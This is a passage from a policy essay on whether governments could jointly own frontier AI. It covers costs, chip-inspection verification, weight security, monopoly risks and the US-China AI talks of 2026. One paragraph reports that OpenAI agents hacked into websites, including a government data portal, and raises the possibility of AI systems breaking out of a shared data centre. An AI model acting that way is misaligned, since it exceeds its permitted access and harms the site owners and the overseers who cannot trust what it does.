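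The size of the United States' lead is also uncertain. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. But by Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind the closed ones in early December. A president would want a much larger share if they judged the lead by chipmaking rather than by models.

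Confidence in its lead may also make a government more willing to talk. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says Trump's belief in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve talks with China. Chan still considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely". The two views are consistent, because a leading state gives up little by discussing safety, but it gives up more by sharing ownership the further ahead it is.

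The example also treats each state as a single person with steady aims. But a president may care most about the next election, and the companies' shareholders, who would lose their profits in a joint project, can lobby against it even if it would make the country safer.

### Money and the present owners

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, or about $2 billion a day, according to a Financial Times count made after the first quarter. The EU has committed just over €20 billion to shared AI infrastructure, which would cover less than two weeks of that spending.

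The comparison exaggerates the gap, since the companies build many of their data centres for paying customers, and a joint project could sell access too. Governments could also find the money if they wanted to, given that they spent about $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2024. Cost is therefore a serious barrier for a coalition without the United States or China, but not for one that includes them.

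If the United States joined, its companies would bring their data centres, and someone would have to pay the companies' owners. Sanders's office values half of the large American AI companies, including the chipmakers, at $7 trillion, so buying all of them would cost $14 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic alone would have cost about $1.8 trillion at their valuations from the first half of the year. If governments borrowed that $1.8 trillion at 4%, the interest would be $72 billion a year, more than 40 times what CERN's members pay.

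Governments could buy the companies without paying cash. When Britain nationalised its coal mines in 1947, it gave the owners government bonds. A joint body could instead give shareholders non-voting shares in itself, so that states gained control and investors kept their claim on the profits. This would cost governments little at first, but it would leave most of the wealth with existing shareholders, which would defeat one of the main purposes of public ownership.

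The parties would also disagree about the price. Investors in these companies are already paying for profits they hope AGI will bring, so governments that paid the market price might overpay enormously if those profits never came. If they offered less, shareholders could sue, and foreign shareholders could sometimes also bring claims under investment treaties.

### Secret projects and stolen weights

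A leading state that joined would want to know that its rivals had stopped racing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were working on, and each developer would keep a record of its training. Inspectors would pick chips at random and repeat small parts of the training to see whether the snapshots matched the record.

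They would not need to check many. Suppose a declared data centre has 100,000 chips and secretly uses 2,000 of them, or 2%, for a forbidden model. If inspectors examined 150 chips at random and could recognise a forbidden snapshot, their chance of finding at least one would be

1 − 0.98<sup>150</sup> ≈ 95%.

The method does not address undeclared chips, and recent events suggest that there are many. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a congressional hearing on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers containing his company's chips, according to Gulf News (*China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*). An inspector would struggle to find these chips if their manufacturer does not know where they are.

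A country can also use chips abroad. Chinese companies have trained models on American chips by renting time in Southeast Asian data centres, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. In November the US government restricted this. Alibaba's chief executive says the company is training its next Qwen model on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. The restrictions have reportedly slowed some Chinese models, but they may make later inspection harder, because records from Nvidia and its suppliers will cover less of China's compute.

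A joint project would also need to protect its model weights from its own members. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, concluded in 2024 that no developer could yet protect weights against a determined operation by the most capable states. A joint project would employ those states' citizens and might place data centres in their territory, whereas a company tries to keep them out. Dividing the encryption keys among members protects a stored copy, but the chips have to decrypt the weights to use them, and whoever guards the building could then try to read them.

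The risk of theft makes joining less attractive. Suppose that, in the first example, there is a 20% chance that a partner steals the model and restarts the race, which each side would then be equally likely to win. The leader would join only if it thought a race had more than about a 35% chance of ending in disaster, compared with 30% without the risk of theft.

AI systems might break out of a shared data centre too. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, asks how Washington or Beijing could convince the other that such an incident was not a deliberate attack. Joint ownership might help, because both governments would have staff on site who could see what had happened.

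### A monopoly with no rival and no exit

Money and better engineering might overcome these barriers, but even a joint project that worked as planned would face an objection of principle. If one body ran all frontier AI, people it treated badly could not turn to a competitor, and a country that left could not lawfully build a replacement. Users who lost access to Fable 5 in June could switch to another company's model, but under MAGIC there would be no other company at the frontier.

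Immanuel Kant made a similar argument about government in 1795. He preferred a federation of independent states to a single world monarchy, which he expected to become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. People can sometimes escape a bad state by moving to a better one, which would be impossible under a world state. An AI monopoly could have comparable power without being a government if most countries' economies and armies depended on its systems.

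A single model could cause harm even if its managers meant well. If doctors everywhere relied on it and it misjudged the dose of a common drug, they would have no independent model to compare it with. If its owners trained it to avoid a political question, it would avoid that question in every country.

Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, argue against a different kind of central control, a single global regulator. They want many overlapping bodies to govern AI. If one fails, others can carry on, and the differences between them work as natural experiments. They compare this with the internet, which has no central governing body.

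The argument is about who makes the rules, but it also applies to ownership, as long as the world can survive the failed experiments. If each laboratory had an independent 2% chance of causing a worldwide catastrophe, the risk from ten laboratories would be about 18%. People who think such a catastrophe is likely therefore have reason to accept a monopoly, while those who think it is unlikely and worry more about who will hold power have reason to refuse one.

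Supporters of a joint project have suggested several safeguards, and others have worked in comparable institutions:

- *A narrow monopoly.* The project would control only the most advanced training, and others could build less capable systems. This keeps some competition, but if the gap grew large, the competition would matter little.
- *Rival laboratories with one owner.* The US government opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory, Livermore, in 1952, partly to give Los Alamos a competitor. Two AI teams could check each other's work in the same way. The owner could still close either one.
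- *Separate bodies to build, inspect and judge.* This works within a state when different people choose the members of each body. In an international project, the same governments would probably choose all of them.
- *An expiry date.* Members would have to renew the treaty after, say, 15 years. By then, whoever controlled the system might not need their consent.
- *A right to leave with a copy of the weights.* This would give members a real exit, but any country that used it could restart the race with a model as good as everyone else's.

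The right to leave is probably members' best protection against abuse of power, but it also undoes the monopoly the most. A treaty cannot guarantee that nobody will race if members can leave with the means to do so. Large states would probably insist on some way out, since leaders who distrust each other are unlikely to sign something irreversible.

### What governments agreed in 2026

An agreement on rules sets requirements for developers, such as testing a model before releasing it. An agreement on pace limits how fast they may advance. Both leave every laboratory with its present owner, whereas an agreement on ownership would change who owns it. Governments discussed rules a good deal in 2026, but there is no public sign that the leading ones discussed shared ownership.

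The widest of these discussions was the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which opened in Geneva on 6 July. *The Table Two Nations Built*, an article in the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, describes it as a forum for all 193 member states that produces an agreed summary but no binding rules. A few days earlier, a UN scientific panel had reported that nearly three-quarters of the computing power in the 500 most powerful AI supercomputers is in the United States. China has most of the rest. The newsletter calls this concentration an "indirect veto", because a government in Nairobi can debate the rules but cannot make a company in California or Hangzhou follow them.

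In September the United States and China held a dialogue on AI for the first time as part of their trade consultations (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*). Bessent proposed that each government warn the other about serious incidents, but he kept chip export controls out of the talks (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The two sides therefore did not discuss who may have the chips, which is the subject closest to ownership.

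When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents and to meet again about AI. In their published texts, the American government announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government an "AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the American term, according to The Straits Times. By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

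When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that both presidents had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, and TechRadar adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

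聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, said that China and the United States had confirmed the next dialogue for 27 November, but it is unclear whether it took place. The topics that Bessent and Gilad Abiri raised for the talks both concern rules. Bessent had expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Abiri suggested in a Caixin opinion piece, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published three days before the planned date, that they next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

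US-China relations worsened at about the same time. On 30 November the US government warned American firms of growing risks in China, and Beijing accused it of "smearing" the country. WPXI reported that Trump and Xi still expected to meet in December at the G20 summit in Miami, so the dialogue may survive the dispute. Running a jointly owned data centre during such a dispute would be much harder than continuing to talk.

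Both governments were also tightening national control over AI. The United States added new chip restrictions, and China proposed export controls on AI tools that can hack and were trained on sensitive data, according to Gulf News. If China adopts these controls, its most capable models may become less available abroad, even though Xi still calls for open cooperation.

Trump objects to international regulation as well as shared ownership. At the Shenzhen summit, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence and would not allow it (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). A government that rejects international rules for its companies is unlikely to give up those companies to international ownership. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House quoted by VOA, wants Congress to pause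 advanced AI and ban superintelligence. That would be a national law, and no group of governments has agreed to anything like it.

The White House accord of 29 September is also national, with no role for foreign governments. According to the Associated Press, Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed a voluntary agreement that relies on the firms to police themselves. It provides for internal controls and outside auditors.

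Smaller powers have come somewhat closer to joint ownership. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said in January that his country was working with other democracies so that it would not have to choose between dominant states and giant cloud companies. Xi has proposed that the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies, share an open-source AI community and a cloud platform. Current AI, a foundation launched in Paris in 2025 with $400 million from governments, charities and companies, funds AI in the public interest. EuroHPC's supercomputers remain the clearest example of joint ownership, but neither the United States nor China is a member of EuroHPC.

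This record is good evidence that the leading states would refuse international ownership now, but weaker evidence of what they would do after a serious accident. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that AI mistakes will repeatedly kill people until a catastrophic one "forces everyone to reconsider". Such an accident would raise the leader's estimate of the risk of a race, perhaps above the threshold. But if it also showed how powerful the technology was, governments might want to win the race even more.

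### Nationalisation as a step or an obstacle

A supporter of international ownership might accept national ownership as a first step. If the US government owned the AI companies, as it owned its atomic plants in 1946, other countries could negotiate with one seller, and compensation for the private owners would already be settled. The government could also order rival laboratories to pool their research, which competition law now makes difficult.

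American atomic policy also shows how national ownership can obstruct sharing. In August 1946, while diplomats were still discussing the Baruch Plan, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act. It put the production of bomb material under public ownership and stopped the government from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. Full cooperation with Britain resumed only in 1958. Public ownership alone did not end the cooperation, since Congress also wanted secrecy. But a government that nationalised AI for military reasons would probably want both.

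The European Coal and Steel Community is a more encouraging precedent. In 1950 France proposed that it and West Germany place their coal and steel under a common authority, so that neither could secretly prepare for war. Six countries signed the founding treaty in 1951. The authority could fine companies, tax their output and, in a crisis, limit production. The treaty did not change ownership, so France's state-owned coal mines and West Germany's private steelworks came under the same rules.

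Britain stayed out of the European Coal and Steel Community. Its Labour government had just nationalised coal and was about to nationalise steel, and Clement Attlee, the prime minister, told Parliament that he would not hand such vital industries to an authority "responsible to nobody". His deputy, Herbert Morrison, reportedly said that the Durham miners would not accept it. Labour had other reasons too, including Britain's ties to the Commonwealth, and France joined even though its coal mines were state-owned. Still, the British case suggests that voters who have recently won control of an industry may be unwilling to share it with foreigners.

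Payments to citizens would add to that reluctance. Under the Sanders bill, each American might receive about $1,000 a year, which would fall to $43 if the money were divided equally worldwide. After nationalisation, a transfer to international ownership would take profits from every voter, rather than mainly from shareholders as it would now. Other governments might also see American nationalisation as preparation for a race and nationalise their own companies.

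A government's willingness to accept international ownership would depend partly on the form of national ownership it already had. With non-voting shares, it would have dividends to lose and no control to share. A golden share would give it a veto it could share without losing dividends. The US government could promise to use its veto over new models only together with its allies, or with China if China accepted the same arrangement for its own companies. No money would change hands and the companies would keep their owners, as in the coal and steel treaty. Congress could also include a future transfer in the original nationalisation law, to take effect once other leading states made the same commitment. A later Congress could repeal the clause, but until then citizens would be told with every payment that they might one day have to share it.
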